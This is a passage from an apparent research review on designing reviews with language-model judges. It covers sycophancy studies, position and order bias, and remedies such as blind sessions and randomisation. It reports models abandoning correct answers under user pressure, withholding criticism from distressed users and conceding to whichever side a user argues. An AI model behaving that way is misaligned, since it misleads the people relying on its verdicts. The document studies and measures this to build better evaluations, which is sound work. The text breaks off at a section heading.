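The way a person's view reaches the model can matter as much as its content. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. They kept the questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer to challenge the other's. In about half of these pairs, the first answer was right and the challenge wrong, and in the rest the reverse was true. Sometimes the challenge came as a follow-up message from the user. In another condition, the model saw the question and both answers together and had to choose the more accurate one.

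| How the model received the other answer | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Side by side with its own answer | 31% | 56% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up with the answer only, neutrally worded | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The figures are averages across the eight models. Seven of them accepted the same full argument more often when it came as a follow-up than when the two answers were shown side by side. GPT-4.1, for example, abandoned a right answer in 23.5 per cent of cases after a follow-up and 13.4 per cent in the side-by-side comparison. The eighth, GPT-4o mini, changed its answer more often in the side-by-side comparison.

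The last row is the most striking because its message contains no argument. It gives the same information as the neutrally worded answer in the third row, yet models abandoned nearly five times as many right answers. Some of them may have taken "The answer should be C" as an instruction to output C, in which case their answers would be a poor measure of what they had concluded. A review tool that passes on a person's terse comment could cause the same confusion.

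The wording of an objection affected how often the models changed their answers far more than how often their final answers were correct. If half of the first answers were correct, final accuracy would be about 62 per cent after the side-by-side comparison, 61 per cent after a full rebuttal and 59 per cent after the flat assertion. But a reviewer model is seldom wrong in as many as half of its disagreements with a person. At the average rates of answer change after a full rebuttal, objections raise accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than about 40 per cent of the disagreements. In the invented example of 1,000 items, the model was wrong in only 31 per cent of disagreements, so letting the person argue with it would make its verdicts less accurate on average.

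### Whose work it is, and who is asking

A person can sway a model without giving an opinion. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) isolates this effect with 60 invented disputes, such as two roommates disagreeing about when to clean up after cooking. The model always received both full accounts and had to pick a side. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" varied, and the researchers averaged over the order.

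Moving the "my side" label shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.3 logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a shift of that size could take a model from 1 per cent support for a position to 99 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average was 16.1. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, so an average near zero would not guarantee that a model treats each case fairly.

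Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found a similar pattern with real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on each post presented as an unnamed narrator's story, then received the same post as a user's own message. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it sometimes withheld that judgement from the user. The rate ranged from 28 per cent of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer.

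Only the first version asked for an evaluation, so some models may have withheld criticism because nobody had requested it. The results on emotion do not have this problem, since they compare messages from users who differ only in their reported mood. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's emotional state raised its sycophancy on the forum posts by 17 to 25 percentage points. Across models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Models often avoided judging what the user had done instead of endorsing it. A review form with a fixed list of verdicts would prevent this evasion, but models could still choose a verdict that is too kind.

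A user's identity can sway a model separately from the user's stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues asked 13 models to comment on American policy questions. The prompt included a description of the user's political type (such as "Committed Conservatives"), a stated opinion, both or neither. The models most swayed by opinions were not necessarily those most swayed by identity. Identity and opinion together generally shifted a model by less than the sum of their separate effects. These results may not carry over from political types to job titles. But if a designer removes a senior reviewer's comment and leaves the reviewer's name and rank at the top of the page, the name and rank may still influence the model.

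### Pressure over several turns

Reviewers who disagree with a model often keep arguing. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese and covered 38 topics, most of them contested. Some users asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, while others argued for one side and never asked. Assistants mirrored whichever side the user took at a median rate of 50 per cent when users asked for an opinion and 79 per cent when they argued.

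In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first called abortion a complex topic with substantial arguments on several sides. By the fourth turn, it concluded that the evidence favoured the user's position. Many questions like this have no correct answer, and an assistant may fairly concede a good point. The stronger sign of sycophancy is that the assistant concedes to opposite sides in separate conversations.

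In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions with known answers about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that might invite stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then had a simulated user claim a wrong answer in one of five ways, from a bare statement to an appeal to authority. In the single-turn version, the claim came with the question. In the multi-turn version, the model answered first, then the user made the claim and asked it to reconsider.

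| Right answers abandoned for the user's wrong one | Claim comes with the question | Claim comes after the model's answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |

Answering first made Grok harder to sway but Claude and Gemini easier, so a designer can't assume that a model will stand by a verdict it has already given. Bare statements of the wrong answer swayed models most overall, ahead of appeals to authority and to what other people thought. In the single-turn version, models abandoned 58 per cent of their right answers after a bare statement and 45 per cent after an appeal to authority. Kim and Khashabi also found that a plain assertion moved models more than a message that gave some reason to agree.

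Islam and colleagues also had a panel of three models judge whether the reasoning before each answer had shifted toward the user's view. On average, the reasoning shifted about as often as the answers changed. For Gemini, the single-turn rates were 18 per cent for reasoning and 17 per cent for answers. In some responses, the reasoning was correct but the final answer reversed its conclusion. In others, the reasoning shifted toward the user's view but the answer stayed right. Usually, though, a wrong verdict came with reasoning that supported it.

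To test whether the reasoning was driving the answer, the researchers gave models back the reasoning they had written before the user's claim and let them answer again. On the mathematical questions, 79 per cent of the changed answers returned to the correct one. This is good evidence that the final answer depends on the reasoning text, but weaker evidence about where the influence begins, because the restored reasoning had already led to the right answer and so supplied most of the solution. In a review, a persuasive explanation beside a model's verdict does not show that the model reached the verdict independently, since the person's opinion may have shaped both.

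### How a model treats its own earlier verdict

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma responds excessively to opposing advice, but also that it is more likely to keep its first answer when that answer is visible. Before asking for a final answer, they either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it changed 39 per cent of the time with the answer visible and 85 per cent with it hidden. Without any advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it had learned nothing new.

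Gemma was still using the question, so simple copying does not explain this. On a trivial task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. It changed 75 per cent of these planted errors, compared with 9 per cent of its real answers. The model favoured an earlier answer only when the conversation presented that answer as its own. When the prompt in another version of the latitude task attributed the visible answer to a different model, the tendency to stick with it disappeared, with change rates of 33 per cent when the answer was visible and 31 per cent when it was hidden.

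The same model can therefore be too stubborn or too compliant, depending on what the conversation contains. Gemma received advice from another model whose accuracy was stated, whereas the simulated users in the experiment by Islam and colleagues asked the model to reconsider. Being asked to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong, which may be why some models became easier to sway after answering. In either case, an organisation that settles a dispute by arguing with the model in the original conversation learns little about who was right.

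Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

### A test with four conditions

Published rates vary so much with the model and the wording that a designer needs figures for the actual review prompt. Judging the same work under four conditions will provide them:

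| Condition | What the prompt adds to the work |
|---|---|
| No view | Nothing |
| Favourable view | "I think this answer is correct." |
| Unfavourable view | "I think this answer is wrong." |
| Third party's view | "Another reviewer thinks this answer is correct", and in a separate run, "wrong" |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect items with known correct verdicts, about half of them sound and half flawed.
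2. Run every item in every condition, each time in a new session, and require a verdict of "right" or "wrong".
3. Run the no-view condition twice, to find out how often verdicts change by chance.
4. For wrong views, take the items that the model judged correctly in the first no-view run. Count the share on which it switches to the wrong view.
5. For right views, take the items that the model misjudged in the first no-view run. Count the share on which it switches to the right view.

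Each item can be paired with one right view and one wrong view, because a favourable view is right only if the item is sound and an unfavourable view is right only if it is flawed. Suppose a model judges 160 of 200 items correctly when it is not shown a person's view (these numbers are invented).

| Verdicts that changed | Right at first, then shown a wrong view (160 items) | Wrong at first, then shown a right view (40 items) |
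|---|---:|---:|
| Second run with no view | 8 (5%) | 8 (20%) |
| User's view | 48 (30%) | 24 (60%) |
| Third party's view | 32 (20%) | 22 (55%) |

A wrong view from the user flips 30 per cent of correct verdicts, 25 points more than chance. The same view from a third party flips 20 per cent, so about 10 points depend on the user being the source. The right-view column is less precise because it rests on only 40 items, which gives the 60 per cent a standard error of about 8 points. Filling that column for a highly accurate model requires a larger set of difficult items.

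The two flip rates can also be used to estimate the effect in practice. Suppose the person is right on 80 per cent of 200 items, independently of the model, and the model keeps its verdict whenever the person's view matches it. Showing the model the person's view would then raise its accuracy from 80 to about 85 per cent, but it would contradict only about 22 of the person's 40 errors, down from 32 without the view.

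The test prompts should use the same wording as the real tool, since a small change in wording can change the result severalfold. When names or job titles accompany the view, it is useful to add the design used by Fu and colleagues, which tests the identity alone, the view alone, both, and neither.

Fixed verdicts also mean that no other model has to rate how sycophantic each reply is. *Pander Score* (2026), a benchmark that relies on such ratings, found that different judge models ranked the tested models similarly but differed on how sycophantic those models were. On one of its measures, GPT-5.4 Mini gave every model a sycophancy score 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did.

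### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

The surest remedy is to withhold the person's view, because no model can be swayed by an opinion that isn't in its input, however the prompt is worded. The main risk is that the view leaks through a file name, a tracked change, the user's stored profile or the phrase "my report". Software should build the prompt from the work alone and not rely on the model to remove the view. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write its own prompts without a person's race or gender, it never stated either, but it left gendered pronouns in 18 to 33 per cent of the prompts.

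If the person's view has to enter the conversation later, the software can save the model's verdict first. That verdict is as blind as one from a process that never shows the model the person's view, provided the adjudicator uses the saved copy. The copy matters because the model may abandon its verdict as soon as the person objects, as the results for Claude and Gemini show. In the diagnosis trial, the form could have sent the model only the case, saved its analysis, and then supplied the physician's answers for comparison.

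Once a person has stated a view in the conversation, the remedy is to start a new session that contains only the work. Kim and Khashabi recommend that anyone who wants to correct a model start a new session and present both answers there for evaluation.

Redacting the case later in the same conversation is not a substitute for a blind review. Christian and Mazor tried this with decisions such as loan approvals, where the model had to ignore the applicant's race and gender. They added a redacted version of the case to the conversation and told the model to consider only that. Differences between racial groups and between men and women were no longer significant, but the average distance between GPT-4.1's individual answers and its truly blind ones rose from 3.9 to 7.3 logits.

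The fresh session's verdict should also go straight to the adjudicator, because passing it back through a model that knows which side is the user's restores some of the bias that the fresh session removed. In the disputes, Christian and Mazor gave the original model the verdict of a blind copy of itself and let it make the final decision. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79 per cent of cases, and sycophancy fell well below the level any instruction achieved. But it followed the copy more often when the copy favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it did not (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy. A simpler reading is that the label "my side" was still in the input and still affected the model's decision.

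A weaker option is to hide the source of the person's view but keep its content, by showing the model both its own answer and the person's without labels. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models abandoned 31 per cent of right answers under this format, compared with 45 per cent when the other answer came in a user's follow-up. Removing the labels also prevents a model from favouring an answer because the model wrote it. The content of the person's view can still influence the model too much, as Gemma's response to a fictitious adviser shows. Comparing answers side by side also introduces position bias, so the model needs to see them in both orders.

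Telling the model to ignore the view is easy, but it did not always work in the diagnosis trial. In Christian and Mazor's disputes, Qwen remained strongly sycophantic under every instruction they tried. GPT-4.1 improved when told to ignore which party was the user, but a significant bias remained. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the opposing party by an average of 5.9 logits. An instruction may therefore replace one bias with another, which the four-condition test would reveal as an excess of verdicts against the user's view. The evidence for assigning the model a role is no stronger. Fu and colleagues found that a political persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user shifted that position.

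Training against sycophancy comes last because most designers can't do it themselves and the evidence is indirect. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. That is encouraging, but a general measure doesn't show how often the model will change its answer on a particular review task. Christian and Mazor cite earlier work in which sycophancy resisted further training, and Islam and colleagues cite a finding that medical training can make a model change its answers more readily. Designers can still benefit from developers' progress by testing several models. In the single-turn tests by Islam and colleagues, the best model gave up 17 per cent of its right answers and the worst gave up 60 per cent, a larger difference than most changes of wording are likely to produce.

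### When withholding the view loses information

Objections also lead models to correct real errors. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models fixed 66 per cent of their wrong answers after a full rebuttal, and they would have reconsidered none of these if the user had said nothing. Withholding the person's view does the most harm when the person knows something that the work does not contain. A physician may have examined the patient, for example, or an editor may have the original document that a quotation came from. A model that hasn't seen the person's view would then have less evidence than the person, so its disagreement would mean less.

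Often the person can supply evidence without giving their opinion. Someone checking the Marie Curie answer could give the model the official citation for the 1911 prize to compare with the sentence, and leave out "I think this is wrong". Arguments are less safe than documents, because a person who argues for a conclusion also reveals it, and models often accept flawed reasoning. Kim and Khashabi found that successful rebuttals tended to be better argued than unsuccessful ones, but the two groups overlapped a great deal.

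Sometimes the person's view is the very thing under review, as when a physician wants criticism of a proposed diagnosis. The model then has to see it, but it can analyse the case blind first. The process would have three steps:

1. The model judges the work alone, and the software saves the verdict.
2. A new session receives the work and any evidence that only the person has, and the software saves a second verdict.
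3. Another session receives the person's view and the saved verdicts, without names, and lists where they differ and what would settle each difference.

A change between the first two verdicts shows the effect of the new evidence. The third session's output is useful as criticism but should not count as an independent vote, because the model has seen the person's answer by then.

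## How the order of items and options changes verdicts

Even when a model never sees a person's opinion, the order of items and options can change its verdict. When it compares two answers, its choice may depend on which one it reads first. When it judges a queue of items in one conversation, its verdict on the fifth may depend on its verdict on the fourth. People working through a queue have the same problem, and they cannot clear their memory between items.

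### Measuring position bias

Many review tools ask a model to choose the better of two answers. To measure position bias, an evaluator runs each pair twice:

1. Show the judge answer A first and answer B second, and record its choice.
2. In a new session, show B first and A second.
3. Count a reversal if the judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, which means that it chose the same slot both times.
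4. Count how often the judge chose the first slot across all the runs.

Step 4 matters more than the count of reversals, though it is easy to leave out. Suppose a judge picks the first slot 60 per cent of the time when two answers are equally good, and its two runs, one in each order, are independent. Its verdict reverses when it picks the same slot twice. It picks the first slot twice in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of pairs and the second slot twice in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, so its verdict reverses in 52 per cent. An unbiased judge that tosses a coin between equal answers reverses in 50 per cent. The two judges differ far more in their share of first-slot choices than in their reversal rate. With 100 pairs, or 200 verdicts, that share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60 per cent from 50.

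A very high reversal rate, however, suggests more than random noise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that noise alone, in a simple model, cannot push reversals above 50 per cent. A Gemma model reversed 78.8 per cent of its verdicts, the rate expected from a judge that ignored the answers and picked the first slot about 88 per cent of the time.

### How biased current judges are

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026. They measured how far the share of each model's verdicts favouring the first answer was from 50 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also judged. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The invented judge above, at 10 points, would be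 more biased than 19 of the 21 models. But the models' figures are averages over all pairs, including those with a clear winner, so their bias between equally good answers is probably larger.

The median reversal rate also rose with difficulty, from 9 per cent on MT-Bench to 17 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder set whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8 to 25 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on the harder set. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, yet its verdicts were the most repeatable of the judges tested for repeatability. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may differ in ordinary use.

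Other tests had mixed results. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested, but did find it in every "typed decision model", a cheaper kind of judge that gives no explanation. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges reversed between 24 and 53 per cent of their verdicts when they had to pick a winner. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older model, reversed 78.7 per cent of its verdicts on one set of long texts.

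The bias can also favour the second slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. The model picked the second slot in both orders on 794 of them and the first slot in both orders on one. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 4.1 points for the same model on MT-Bench. Evaluators therefore have to measure position bias on the task and prompt they will actually use.

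### Averaging, discarding and adjusting

Suppose a judge with no position bias would pick the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 60 per cent of the time, its bias multiplies those odds by 1.5 when the better answer comes first and divides them by 1.5 when it comes second. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90 per cent of the time, the factor is 9.

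| | No bias | 60% judge | 90% judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picks the better answer when it comes first | 80% | 86% | 97% |
| Picks the better answer when it comes second | 80% | 73% | 31% |
| Average over both orders | 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Pairs on which the verdict reverses | 32% | 34% | 68% |
| Accuracy on the remaining pairs | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Averaging both orders gives neither answer an advantage from its position, but it doubles the number of runs. It also weakens the judge's preference for the better answer, from 80 to 64 per cent in the last column. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this loss in *OSCAR*. They define a judge's sensitivity as how strongly a difference in quality shifts its preference, measured in log-odds. They define *D* as the judge's rate of first-slot choices minus its rate of second-slot choices when the answers are equally good. When the answers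 are close in quality, averaging reduces the measured sensitivity to about 1 − *D*² of its true value. The 60 per cent judge, with *D* = 0.2, therefore keeps about 96 per cent of its sensitivity, while the 90 per cent judge, with *D* = 0.8, keeps about 36 per cent.

For 15 real judges, the value after averaging was a median of 93 per cent of the adjusted value, but for Llama-4-Scout it was 54 per cent. This matters most to an organisation that combines several judges and weights them by sensitivity, because it may drop a judge that can tell good answers from bad but has a strong position bias.

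When swapping the order of two answers reverses the verdict, many evaluators record a tie. This can leave A tied with B and B tied with C, even though A beats C. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, instead added up the probabilities that the judge assigned to each outcome in the two orders. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of small sets of answers with contradictory comparisons fell from 15.2 to 4.4 per cent. Some of those contradictions may have been harmless, since A can be clearly better than C even when B is too close to either of them to separate. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which Norman and colleagues say most providers do not expose.

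Discarding reversals also takes two runs per pair and, in the example, removes a third of the pairs for the 60 per cent judge and two-thirds for the 90 per cent judge. Accuracy on the remaining pairs is the same for all three judges because the position effects cancel when both orders agree. Real accuracy would be lower than 94 per cent, since a model that misreads an answer once is likely to misread it again. The remaining pairs are also easier than average, because close comparisons reverse more often, so accuracy on them overstates the judge's overall accuracy.

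In a review process, it is better to send reversals to the adjudicator than to discard them. If one answer is better, one of the two conflicting verdicts is right, but the model has given no reliable sign of which. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the second run by predicting a reversal from the model's activations during the first. This would work only for models whose activations the evaluator can read.

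Statistical adjustment estimates the position effect and removes it. Liu and colleagues fit this equation to a large set of comparisons:

log-odds that the first answer wins = sensitivity × (first answer's score − second answer's score) + position effect

The statistical model gives each judge its own sensitivity and position effect. The full version adds terms for length and for whether an answer comes from the judge's own family of models. On 65,208 judgements from four older datasets, adding the position effect reduced prediction error (log loss) by 14 to 23 per cent. On three of the datasets, adding it also changed which three judges looked least sensitive. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, matching the human votes.

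Adjusting for position doesn't require running each comparison twice if the order varies from pair to pair, but it does require many judgements and a record of which answer came first. It estimates scores for candidates that appear in many comparisons, such as competing models, and does not settle a dispute about a single pair. It also cannot recover a preference that is absent from the judge's verdicts. One judge chose the first answer in more than 99 per cent of swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity in a held-out test was zero even after adjustment. *DIAL* (2026) combines position-adjusted model verdicts with a small number of human comparisons, which also ties the scores to what people prefer.

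People cannot judge the same pair twice with a fresh mind, so when reviewers are human, the software should randomise and record which option comes first. It should do the same for the order of speakers in a debate.

### Queues in which the previous verdict matters

Judging many items in one prompt saves money because the model reads the instructions only once, but earlier verdicts can influence later ones. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept or reject the same 30 research proposals. Each model judged the full set 200 times, each time in a single context and a new random order.

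Gemini accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that came after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 8.9). Even a judge with no memory would show a small gap, because a good proposal that it has just accepted cannot come up again, which leaves the other 29 slightly worse on average. This would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points, if the judge always gave each proposal the same verdict, and less if its verdicts varied. The rest of Gemini's gap arises because it is less likely to repeat its previous verdict.

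Li and Ding separate these effects with a statistical model of each verdict:

log-odds of acceptance = proposal's quality + effect of the previous verdict + effect of being first + strictness of that batch

All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal if they had just accepted one. In the fitted model, a proposal that Gemini would accept 50 per cent of the time after a rejection would be accepted 37 per cent of the time after an acceptance. This drop is bigger than the raw gap in acceptance rates because most proposals are not borderline, and because Gemini was stricter in some batches than in others, which makes neighbouring verdicts more alike. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance would fall from 50 to 26 per cent, and the two verdicts before the last one also had an effect. Claude was also more likely to accept the first proposal in a queue. Its fitted model implies that, with six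 equally good proposals, it would accept the first 91 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent of the time.

Li and Ding show that if a judge sees the same items in many random orders, its average verdict identifies the best item as long as that item is clearly ahead of the next. Comparing groups of items by their average verdicts is riskier. Suppose the judge accepts each of two proposals in one group 88 per cent of the time, and accepts the two in another group 50 and 98 per cent of the time. The groups have about the same average quality in log-odds, but their average acceptance rates are 88 and 74 per cent.

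In simulations of groups with equal average quality but different spreads, an ordinary test found a false difference 18 per cent of the time with 30 batches and 55 per cent with 150, so collecting more data made the error more likely. The difference is not an error for someone who only wants to know what share of each group the judge would accept, and they can use the plain average. The problem comes from the curved relation between log-odds and percentages, so it would remain even if the judge had no memory of earlier items.

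### When the first assessment spreads

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. An AI meta-reviewer, a model that judges other reviewers' criticisms, also assessed many criticisms of the same paper in one conversation. One set of human reviews seemed to include comments on a different paper. The meta-reviewer concluded that the reviewer had read the wrong paper, and it dismissed that reviewer's later comments for that reason too. Some of those later comments, such as those on silicon heat sinking and measurement temperatures, were about the right paper, and the scientists rated them correct.

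Here, later verdicts shift towards the earlier one. The other examples are weaker evidence. On another paper, the meta-reviewer rated three similar concerns about replication as significant, while the experts rated them marginally significant. A model that overrates replication would give the same ratings even if it judged each concern in a separate session. Kim and colleagues recommend judging each criticism independently or resetting the model before each one, but their evidence consists of selected cases. To find out how often an early assessment influences later ones, someone would have to have the model judge the same criticisms in several orders and also one at a time.

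The difference in direction may come from how the items were related. The 30 proposals were unrelated, so an earlier proposal could serve only as a standard of comparison. A conclusion about a reviewer, however, seems to apply to all of that reviewer's comments. Some carry-over is reasonable, as when a reviewer has read the wrong paper, but not when the comment being judged contradicts the conclusion.

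### Admissions officers and online shoppers

There is more evidence on people, but it is harder to interpret. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, analysed 26,174 decisions by 117 academics rating applicants to an American graduate programme. They also collected 3,570 decisions from 90 online workers, who read product reviews and said whether the product interested them.

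For each decision, the researchers counted how many decisions the person had made since last accepting something. The correlation between that number and acceptance was −0.25 in admissions and −0.22 for products, so rejections tended to follow rejections. This could reflect a pull towards the previous verdict, but differences between reviewers could produce the same pattern. Suppose one reviewer accepts half of all files and another accepts a tenth, and neither is influenced by earlier decisions. If both judge the same number of files, the pooled acceptance rate is 43 per cent after an acceptance and 24 per cent after a rejection, because most of the rejections come from the strict reviewer.

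Echterhoff and colleagues also describe the opposite effect, in which a reviewer who has rejected many weak applicants becomes more willing to accept a borderline one. They compared the reviewers' decisions with those of a statistical classifier that had no information about order. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less the classifier's assessment supported the reviewer's decision. That could reflect contrast with the weak applicants, but tiredness or an unusual run of files could also explain it. The reviewers chose their own reading order, so they may have read similar files in a row.

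The researchers then changed the order of the product reviews. Agreement with the star ratings rose by 3 per cent when a simple rule alternated strong and weak products, and by about 7 per cent when a learning algorithm chose what to show next. This suggests that order influences people's decisions, although a stranger's star rating is a poor measure of whether a product should interest someone else. The algorithm may also have changed the mix of products people saw.

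| Items in the queue | Judges | Pull | Main strength or weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Three models | Away from the previous verdict | 200 random orders of the same items |
| Criticisms of one paper | AI meta-reviewer | Towards the earlier assessment | Selected cases, with no test of other orders |
| Graduate applications | 117 academics | Unclear: towards in the correlation, away in the researchers' account | Reviewers chose the order and differed in strictness |
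| Product reviews | 90 online workers | Unclear, for the same reason | Random order at first, but workers differed in how much interested them |

The direction of the order effect can vary, so the designer of a review queue has to measure it for each kind of judge and task before correcting for it.

### Are order effects unavoidable in language models?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that order effects follow from the way language models read. Most such models process text from left to right in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The argument has three premises:

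- The model gives some weight, called attention, to earlier tokens when it processes later ones.
- No token can draw on anything that comes after it.
- The model's output depends on where content stands as well as on what it is.

They derive three theorems from these. First, reordering some input will change the probability of some output. Second, an irrelevant number placed before a question always has some effect on the answer. Third, removing order effects exactly, by averaging over every possible order, takes *n*! runs for *n* items.

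The first theorem adds little to its premises, because the third premise already states that position affects the output. It also doesn't show how large the effect is or that it favours whatever comes first. To explain why models would favour what comes first, Wu and colleagues argue that early tokens receive more total attention because more tokens come after them. But their proof cancels two sums that are equal only if later tokens attend equally to both positions. A model that attends mostly to recent text could favour what comes last, and Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second summary.

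Under the second theorem, any trace of the number inside the model counts as an influence on its answer, but a model can process an irrelevant number and still give the same verdict. A right-or-wrong verdict can carry at most 0.69 nats of information, so Wu and colleagues' rough estimate of the minimum influence, 3.2 nats, cannot apply to it.

The third theorem is only a limited obstacle in practice. Two options have only two orders, so averaging over both takes two runs. Thirty items have about 2.7 × 10³² orders, but an evaluator who can accept a small error needs only a random sample. By Wu and colleagues' formula, 100 random orders leave an error of about 5 percentage points in the worst case. Judging each item in its own session removes the need to average over item orders.

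Wu and colleagues also ran two experiments on people. In the first, 289 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi after seeing a number that was clearly too high or too low. The number pulled estimates towards it more strongly when people saw it before some background information than after it. On the researchers' index, where lower values mean stronger anchoring, the average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came second. They report a standardised difference of 0.52, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that their theory predicted, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, which is above that range. In the second experiment, with 175 participants, the order mattered more when people had to remember six digits than two.

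These experiments support showing people the evidence before anyone else's number. So does the earlier finding that an AI summary shifted attitudes less when people had already read the customer reviews. The experiments do not test the theorems, because people do not read under the constraint the theorems assume.

A single left-to-right reading does not guarantee that order will make no difference, so telling a model to ignore the order is not a safeguard. The argument does not establish that every model judge has a bias large enough to matter, and the figures of 0.2 and 0.4 points for the best models on MT-Bench suggest that some do not. The paper's practical advice, to randomise the order and combine verdicts from several orders, is sound even if its theorems prove less than it claims.

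### A procedure for controlling order

1. **Judge one item per context where the budget allows.** Start a new session for each item, with the same instructions and no earlier verdicts. If the judge needs a standard of comparison, put the same reference examples in every prompt, in the same order. For a choice between two options, run both orders and send reversals to the adjudicator.
2. **Otherwise, use a random order.** Draw a new one for each batch and each reviewer, and do not sort items by date, author or expected quality. For a small pool and few batches, a Williams design can help. It places every item equally often in each position and equally often straight after each other item. In Li and Ding's simulations with six items, it raised the chance of finding the best one by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, and made no detectable difference for one modelled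 on Gemini.
3. **Record positions.** Save each item's place in the queue, the verdict before it, the batch and the reviewer. For comparisons, save which option came first.
4. **Repeat some items.** Give a model the same items in several batches and also alone in a new session, so that the difference shows what the queue adds. Give people a few items twice, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember them, and arrange for some repeats to follow a strong item and others a weak one.
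5. **Calculate an adjusted estimate.** Compare verdicts on the same item after an acceptance and after a rejection, separately for each reviewer. With enough data, fit Li and Ding's equation and report the quality estimates alongside the raw acceptance rates. Thirty batches may be too few. In their simulations of 30 items, one version of the adjusted test gave false alarms 18 per cent of the time with 30 batches, and 6 to 8 per cent with more. If each person goes through the queue only once, the data cannot support a reliable correction to any single verdict, so give borderline items to a second reviewer who sees them in a different order.

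## What to show the reviewer: verdicts, evidence, critiques or debates

Besides a verdict, a model that checks a piece of work usually produces other material, such as sources, a list of doubts or an argument. The software can show the reviewer any part of this and hide the rest. This table orders the options roughly from least to most revealing of the model's conclusion, although the last one need not show which answer the model prefers.

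| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and quotations | Whether they are sound and support the work | The model may have left out the decisive source |
| Questions to investigate | The answers, by looking them up | The questions may lead away from the error |
| Critique of specific points | Whether each alleged fault is real | Faults that the critique misses may go unexamined |
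| Verdict with explanation | Each step of the reasoning | A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing |
| Argument for one answer | The claims the adviser chose to make | Nobody presents the contrary evidence |
| Arguments for both answers | The points on which the two sides conflict | A weak case can look as good as a strong one, and both sides may share an error |

### Sources without a verdict

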